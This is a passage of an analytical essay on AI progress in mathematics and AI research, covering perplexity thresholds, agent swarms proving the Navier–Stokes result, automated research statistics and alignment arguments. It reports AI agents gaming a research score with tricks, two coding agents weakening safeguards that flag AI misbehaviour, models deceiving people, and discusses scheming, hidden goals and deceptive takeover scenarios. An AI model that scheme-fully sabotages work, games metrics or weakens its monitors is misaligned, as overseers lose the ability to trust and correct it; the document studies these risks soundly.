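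Perplexity also misses much of AI's progress. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity despite being released almost three years apart, because most of the improvement came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit based on perplexity alone would have registered almost none of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this, and Mint's *Explained* reports other weaknesses he lists. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models near that floor, smaller and smaller gains in perplexity will represent larger and larger improvements in ability, making the scale harder to interpret when that matters most.

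OpenAI suggests using the measure alongside other tests. It also proposes that developers pass the first limit only after showing that they can still reliably detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A company could check this without knowing which new abilities lie beyond the limit. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's test text. The two companies' scores are comparable because their models divide text into the same tokens, which most other developers' models do not.

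## Mathematics, from contest problems to Navier–Stokes

The mathematical results that Pachocki linked to a log-perplexity of 0.76 followed very rapid progress. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the big news in mid-2025 was OpenAI and Google DeepMind winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

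### Contest problems and FrontierMath

A contest problem has a known answer and a fairly short solution. According to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026), AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors at the end of 2025. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still put the best models' ability at about the level of a contest problem, though he thought better elicitation would probably improve their results.

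FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has much harder problems. They too have known answers, but Epoch AI keeps them private. In late 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro attempted the 48 problems then in Tier 4, the hardest group, and solved six (13%) in each of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 (31%), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a second version of the tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI reported 98% for its new model in *GPT-6 Astra* and called the tier saturated.

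OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, which could have inflated its models' scores. GPT-5 Pro's results show no sign of this. Across its two runs combined, the model solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%).

### Open problems and the Millennium Prizes

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Within a week, people had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

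In August an early version of Astra solved ten open problems using about $2,000 of computation at public prices. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven famous problems. Brown added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem.

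A month later OpenAI spent a great deal on one of them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes OpenAI's effort, which began on 1 September. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove versions of the problem in which the flow always stays smooth, and other groups to prove versions in which it can break down. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours.

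The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, the staff switched to a newer version of the model. They also used Codex to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, found a proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid initially at rest reach infinite speed.

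The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that all 300 billion would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

People chose the problem, divided up the work and decided when to concentrate on one question, but OpenAI does not report that they supplied any mathematics. Earlier mathematicians had supplied a lot of the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built singular flows by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Their method produced the breakdown, but with an outside force too irregular for the prize, so the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Credit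 for the result is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from unpublished work he and Alpöge had done with its models, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result with no outside force, so the breakdown comes entirely from the fluid's own motion. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes both announcements.

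In October, an OpenAI model solved half of another prize problem by proving that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. The other half, the "mass gap", requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November. The two halves are steps of one task, and finishing the first doesn't show how hard the second will be.

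### Whether the small successes predicted the large ones

The order of events was what most people would have guessed, with contest problems first, hard problems with known answers next and open problems last. The speed surprised nearly everyone. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in August 2025 he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. (These scores are not for Tier 4 alone, where the record in January 2026 was 31%.)

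Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. He set them about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and the faster one continued. He also misread low scores. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark with scores near zero can be only a few doublings from half solved.

Forecasts about open problems were worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by December 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and work that needs a new idea. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, came closer. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, from December 2025, he expected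 AI to sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years and settle a few high-profile ones.

The gap Todd expected did exist, but not for long. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given its agents, a success rate of 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the original list. The company's public model had already scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the answers are known. OpenAI did not publish the failures, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem its agents still could not solve.

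OpenAI chose those 4,000 problems itself. A ranking of open problems by how often papers mention them does not depend on any company's choices. Using such a ranking, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than people had resolved between 1992 and 2025.

Successes on closely related problems were better guides than benchmark scores. When their agents had just solved the Euler problem, OpenAI's staff moved them to Navier–Stokes, correctly inferring that they could solve that too. The October release also included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians saw as a step toward the full one. Even so, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the proof of the full hypothesis a "very big leap forward" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

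Failure was also a poor predictor. Within five weeks of the unsuccessful attempts in August, it was clear that the Millennium problems were not out of reach. By then OpenAI had a stronger model and a budget thousands of times larger than the roughly $200 per problem it had spent on its ten August solutions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model and the budget each contributed.

### Why one success is enough

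A mathematician who can recognise a correct proof needs only one. If N independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. As with rare harmful answers over many requests, the chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For a problem that an agent solves once in 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| Attempts (N) | Chance of at least one proof |
|---|---|
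| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

In a chain of steps, by contrast, the chance of success is pⁿ, which shrinks as the number of steps grows.

Benchmark scores from one or two attempts can therefore greatly understate what a large group of agents could do. If each of 48 problems had a one in 1,000 chance of being solved, a model that tried each problem once would score zero 95% of the time. With 10,000 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve them all. Testers cannot easily detect chances this small, since ten failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a successor benchmark of 68 open problems in which every system gets a fixed budget. This makes the scores comparable, but a system could still solve more problems if its developer spent more.

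The formula exaggerates the benefit of extra attempts when p varies between problems, as it does between METR's tasks. GPT-5 Pro's two runs on Tier 4 solved six problems each, four of them the same, for a total of eight. If the model had had the same one in eight chance on every problem, the runs would usually have shared none or one, and together they would have solved about 11. Extra attempts helped, but mostly on the few problems already within the model's reach.

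The Navier–Stokes agents also worked together, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Sharing partial results can help far more than repeating independent attempts. Suppose a proof needs ten intermediate results, and an agent has a 10% chance of proving each one. An agent that tries to prove all ten in a single attempt will succeed, on average, once in ten billion attempts. If a checker confirms each result separately, 100 short attempts at each, or 1,000 in total, give a 99.97% chance of proving all ten. This calculation assumes that somebody already knows which ten results to aim for, which is often the hardest part of an open problem. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done much of that work for Navier–Stokes.

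### What the check has to do

Lean makes enormous searches practical because checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Alpöge's Riemann proof was 17 million lines long, and independent groups confirmed it within a day. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a public website where some agents produced valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, which satisfied the checker but did not solve the original problems.

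Large numbers of attempts make a weak check worse. Suppose again that one attempt in 1,000 is right, and that a reviewer mistakenly accepts 1% of the wrong ones. From 10,000 attempts, the reviewer will accept about ten right answers and 100 wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Even in mathematics, only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three results and repaired 14 others within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

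A proof checker also tests only whether a proof is correct. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour for mathematicians under 40, warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, new questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter. If understanding is part of the task, a correct proof that nobody can follow is only a partial success.

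### Tasks that many attempts do not help

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, so an AI's success there is weak evidence of how it will do on tasks that lack a reliable check. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a plan to reform a tax agency or negotiate a treaty, and officials given ten thousand drafts would still have to choose among them. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes a similar point about physics, where only experiments can decide between theories that are equally sound on paper.

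Experiments are also expensive. An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average to get one success, so an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 times needs about 1,000. A failed proof attempt may cost a few dollars or less. If every attempt needed a $10,000 laboratory experiment, one success would cost about $10 million, and running a thousand experiments in sequence could take decades. Hacking an undefended network is closer to mathematics, because a failed attempt wastes only time.

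Skill at mathematics may not carry over to other work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on Epoch AI's combined mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software one. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that people had long said this result would be the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI considers that reading, but also the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The proof was not a pivotal act by Arbital's definition.

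If a task allows only one attempt, N is 1 and the chance of success is p. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance, having more copies of it doesn't raise that chance unless they can improve it by rehearsing beforehand.

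## AI research, from short assignments to the whole job

AI research lies between mathematics, where agents can discard a thousand failed proofs, and tasks that allow only one attempt. Much of it consists of small experiments that produce a score, and agents can run many of these cheaply. But a company can afford only a few full-size training runs, and its researchers have to choose which ideas go into each one before they know how well those ideas will work at that scale.

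An AI that could do the whole job of AI research could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. If this process, called recursive self-improvement, went quickly, people would have little time to notice and correct mistakes. The same AI could also do alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Handing that work to AI is the main proposal for reaching safety through many smaller steps that people can check, rather than through the single dangerous act that Yudkowsky thinks necessary.

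### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

The tasks are ordinary requests that researchers made during their work, so OpenAI had to estimate how long each would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. For its first such figures, published in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the results and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving those tasks out makes the success rate look too high if agents do worst on them. OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

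OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of open-ended ones. If routine tasks made up 26% of requests in March and 72% in October, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46% even if the agents hadn't improved. A shift that large in seven months would be surprising, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

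Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The figures below are for roughly August to October 2026. Those for the broad categories of communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
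| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows people to specify the task and step in when the agent goes wrong, and they had done so at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

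### Why faster tasks need not mean faster research

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that AI makes 80 days of the work instant and free but cannot help with the other 20. The project now takes 20 days, so it goes five times as fast. Further progress on the automated part cannot make it any faster. More generally, if AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

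1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning about computers that split their work among many processors.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share goes ten times as fast | Overall speed if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
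| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The limit in the last column rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Steady progress on small research tasks could therefore have a modest effect for a long time and a dramatic one soon afterwards, with no jump in the success rate on any task. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If they do more of the work that has become faster, they may gain somewhat more than it predicts.

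Delegation also takes time, because somebody has to check the result. TechRadar reports that work the agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability q, and checking its work takes a fraction c of the time a person would need to do the task. If the person has to redo failed tasks from scratch, the average time is c + (1 − q) of the original, so delegating saves time only when q is larger than c. With a 46% success rate and checks that take a tenth of the original time, tasks take 64% as long on average. At the 25% success rate for code that serves models, a researcher who needs a quarter of the original time for checking saves no time.

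OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It says computing power is another limit, because an experiment that an agent designs in a minute still has to run. High-level planning made up a very small share of what its agents wrote.

Agents have also contributed few of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers on the model's initial training credited people with every central idea, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Several complained that agents lack "research taste",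 judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. One interviewee had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

The amount of work agents do has grown much faster than any measure of results. By October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day, eleven times as much as in May. OpenAI's index of its models' abilities has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A similar index from Epoch AI has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two combine different tests. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the September figures showed 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday but no matching increase in scientific output.

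### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic, which counts delegation differently, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude itself made some of the ratings.

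For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent eleven weeks at the company studying whether its models were improving faster than they used to. Since October 2025, the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

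Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

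Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This could be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work go 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. But the staff may be wrong, like the developers in METR's 2025 trial who believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

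METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence could show other developers how to go faster.

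This uncertainty affects Anthropic's safety policy, which sets the threshold for AI research at about a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 times spans that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

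### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the author who expected the fastest progress had given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

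METR's report was their largest single piece of evidence. From it they inferred that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Roughly, they calculated that progress is now 1.9 times its old pace and that AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. The same calculation with METR's figure for all developers gives 1.3, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So whether the evidence is surprising depends largely on which models METR compares.

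Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to predict the arrival date. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the simulated futures that match the 1.7 estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These dates support each other less than they seem to, because several of the methods use the same evidence and assume that recent trends will continue.

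Such scenarios extrapolate from coding to research as a whole. A defender of the idea, replying to a post on Interconnects, suggests that AI may fully automate research engineering within a few years, and that people working without AI might then need about five more years to automate all of AI research. If the automated engineers sped this up fivefold, it would take one year. By Amdahl's law, however, even if engineering took no time at all, the work would go five times as fast only if engineering had made up at least 80% of it.

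Naam mainly objects that the trends come from clean tests. He calculates that on real tasks inside the companies, models reach 80% success only on work that takes a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. This is good evidence that agents are still unreliable in everyday work, but weaker evidence about the pace of research, because a laboratory can still gain a lot from agents that fail often if the failures waste little and are easy to spot. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he thinks people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier.

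The forecasters' record is mixed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up from AI itself was only 17% of what they had predicted. By November, the forecasters thought this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either it rose very quickly, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

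Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon would show that an AI can replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, but that method also requires them to assume how large the speed-up will be once people are no longer needed.

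### Alignment research by AI

In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published *Our Approach to Alignment Research*, OpenAI's plan for handing alignment research to AI. The company would train models with human feedback, then train models to help people judge other models' work, and finally train models to do the research itself. People would spend more and more of their time reviewing that research. The plan relied on the claim that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it. Leike, Schulman and Wu hoped that a fairly narrow system of about human ability would be enough, and would be easier to align than one much smarter than people. They admitted that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous if it was misaligned.

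In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, starting by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left the company. Leike moved to Anthropic, which has since published experiments where AI agents do parts of alignment research.

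One of these, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), gave an agent a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal. The agent could question the model and examine its internal workings, and it found the goal in about 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but the agent that reads the findings still has to recognise the right answer. Anthropic could check the answer because it had planted the goal, but nobody would have a known answer to check against for a model that had become misaligned by accident.

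A 2026 Anthropic experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, gave agents the open research problem of finding a training method that brings out a strong model's full ability when it trains on a weaker model's imperfect labels. This stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher gets 60% right and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 0.5 means it got 70%.

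Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97, using about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but 0.47 on new coding tasks. When Anthropic tried the method in training one of its own full-size models, it gave no statistically significant improvement. The agents also looked for ways around the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and had the stronger model learn that answer without using the teacher. The researchers caught such tricks and excluded them.

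The experiment shows that agents can do useful alignment research when a score measures their progress. But a score can mislead. The result that looked almost perfect on the original tasks was weaker on new ones and disappeared at full scale.

### Whether people can check the hardest parts

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several ways that automating this research could fail. People may be unable to tell good research from bad, even if the AI is trying to help. The AI may be scheming, meaning it pretends to cooperate while pursuing other aims, and may withhold its best work or sabotage it. Or AI companies may not give the work enough time and money before they build something more dangerous.

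The first problem is more serious for some kinds of research than for others. Some alignment work aims to improve a score, and some consists of ordinary experiments whose design and results other scientists can examine and repeat. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual work, such as an argument that a training method will still be safe for an AI much more capable than any that exists. Experiments may not be able to settle such an argument in time, and human experts already disagree about many of them. He suggests automating the experimental work first, then using the results to learn how to judge conceptual work and detect scheming. He thinks the plan could fail but has a real chance of success.

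Critics doubt that moving from short assignments to larger ones reaches the hardest part of the research. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a likelier danger than deliberate deception is "slop", research that convinces the people who asked for it but does not solve the problem. An AI can produce slop without intending to deceive, because its training rewards what reviewers approve. If the reviewers do not understand the problem, more slop only makes them more confident.

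Leike had replied to an earlier form of this argument in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022). Like Christiano, he thought that judging work is generally easier than producing it, and he added that AI can help people judge. The reply is convincing for research that makes testable predictions. But in conceptual work, the AI that helps with the review may share the mistakes of the AI that wrote the argument, just as copies of one model can all vote for the same wrong step in a long chain. Such a review is stronger evidence if the reviewers have first caught deliberately planted errors.

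### Whether the steps add up

This route does avoid one part of the argument that no weak task is pivotal, because nobody has to impose anything on the world and each piece of research is a proposal that people can test or reject. If alignment research by AI were good enough, it could be pivotal in Arbital's sense without stopping any rival, as in Arbital's example of fifty sped-up researchers.

It is less clear how dangerous the helpers need to be. Claude Opus 4.6 did useful work on a well-defined problem months before OpenAI rated any model Critical for hacking. But by the time agents could complete about half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks, the company had given its best models that rating, so those models were no longer passively safe. Agents that do safety work also have access to the systems that would catch their mistakes. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that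 two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

Later steps also depend on earlier ones. If each generation of AI helps to align the next, a hidden flaw in one can undermine the checks on its successor. If each handover from one generation to the next has a 95% chance of going well, and a bad one can't be repaired, ten handovers will all go well about 60% of the time. People could do much better if they noticed failures and went back, but that requires a check that doesn't depend on the generation that failed.

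Amdahl's law applies here too, and AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research. Work on making models more capable usually produces a score, but some of the most important alignment work does not. If AI did 95% of capability research instantly but only 80% of alignment research, capability research could go 20 times as fast and alignment research five times as fast. Lifland and colleagues, who think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, want the whole industry to pause before building one. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

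## Good conduct learned on weak tasks and tested on strong ones

Developers teach a model good conduct by rewarding the answers and actions they approve of, on tasks that people can fully check and where a bad action does little harm. An AI that does alignment research or other strong tasks has to behave as intended on work that nobody can fully check. Yudkowsky argues that conduct learned in such training will fail on the tasks where it matters most.

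### Training where failure is survivable

In points 3 and 10 to 15 of his essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot teach an AI not to kill people by letting it do things that could kill people and correcting it afterwards. Developers have to train it in conditions where it cannot do great harm, and what it learns there must still hold once it can.

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. An agent faces one when it moves from small software repairs, where a reviewer reads every changed line, to converting the tax agency's records, where nobody may be able to check the result. Somebody will probably notice if the agent's skill doesn't carry over to the larger task, but perhaps nobody will notice if its good conduct doesn't.

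In point 11 Yudkowsky adds that the real task would be impractical to rehearse even if it were safe. A program can learn a game by losing it a million times, but it couldn't learn to destroy the world's GPUs by failing a thousand times, because people would notice the first few attempts.

He calls the first use of an AI able to cause a catastrophe the "first critical try". He claims that developers cannot learn from the failure that matters most, because nobody would be left to correct it, though he doesn't deny that they can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. He would still accept an AI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

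His 2025 book with Nate Soares describes this problem as a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it.

In points 12 to 14, Yudkowsky explains why tests before the gap might miss the important problems. An AI has no reason to consider replacing its developers until it could plausibly do so, so the first real test of its conduct in that situation comes when failure is already fatal. He also gives a rough estimate of how many problems would appear late. Suppose a superintelligence has eleven serious alignment problems, and one of them, deliberately deceiving its developers, first appears at a dangerous level of ability. With no other information about their order, deception is equally likely to be in any position, so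 on average five of the other ten problems would appear after it.

That estimate depends on deception appearing late. Models that are far from superintelligent have already shown cruder forms of it, including in the July 2026 incident described below. This weakens the estimate, though deceiving a stranger to finish a task is a much smaller deception than hiding one's aims from one's developers for months.

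### Why abilities might carry over better than conduct

Yudkowsky argues in points 21 and 22 that skill is more likely than good conduct to carry over to harder tasks. A wrong belief about the world leads to failed predictions, and training corrects it. The same methods of finding out what is true work almost everywhere, so an AI that learns them on small tasks can use them on large ones. Nothing similar corrects a bad aim that happens to fit the training tasks.

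Suppose one agent tries to produce working programs and another tries to produce programs that reviewers accept. On small repairs that careful reviewers check, both do the same things and earn the same rewards, so training does not favor the first. They behave differently only on work that reviewers cannot judge. By contrast, if either agent misunderstood what a line of code does, its repairs would fail in both settings.

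Soares named this idea the "sharp left turn" in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to carry over to many new fields at once, and that its alignment will turn out to have been shallow at the same moment. Yudkowsky, in point 15, cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped people to leave many descendants, and for most of human history their desires served that end fairly well. Then technology advanced much faster than selection could respond, and people with the same desires invented contraception.

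This is one example of a process that differs from AI training in many ways, and critics of the argument focus on those differences. We also can't tell from the argument how shallow a trained model's conduct is. Researchers have tried to measure that by training strong models on weak supervision and by looking at what models do on long tasks.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People supervising an AI more capable than themselves will sometimes approve the wrong thing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, studies a present-day version of this problem, with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman AI.

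The small model learned from correct answers, then labelled new examples, some of them wrongly, and the large model trained on those labels. Anthropic's automated researchers later worked on the same problem, and the score they tried to raise comes from this experiment. Burns and colleagues called it the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score).

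The best score is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student 82%, and the best score is 90%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 0.6, between the teacher's score and the best score. The student is wrong 18% of the time, although 30% of the labels it trained on were wrong.

A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot from reading text, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which part of that knowledge the task needs. Scattered mistakes in the labels are hard to learn because they follow no pattern, but consistent mistakes are easier. If the teacher always approved programs that passed their tests, even faulty ones, the student could learn to do the same, and more training would only make it better at copying the error.

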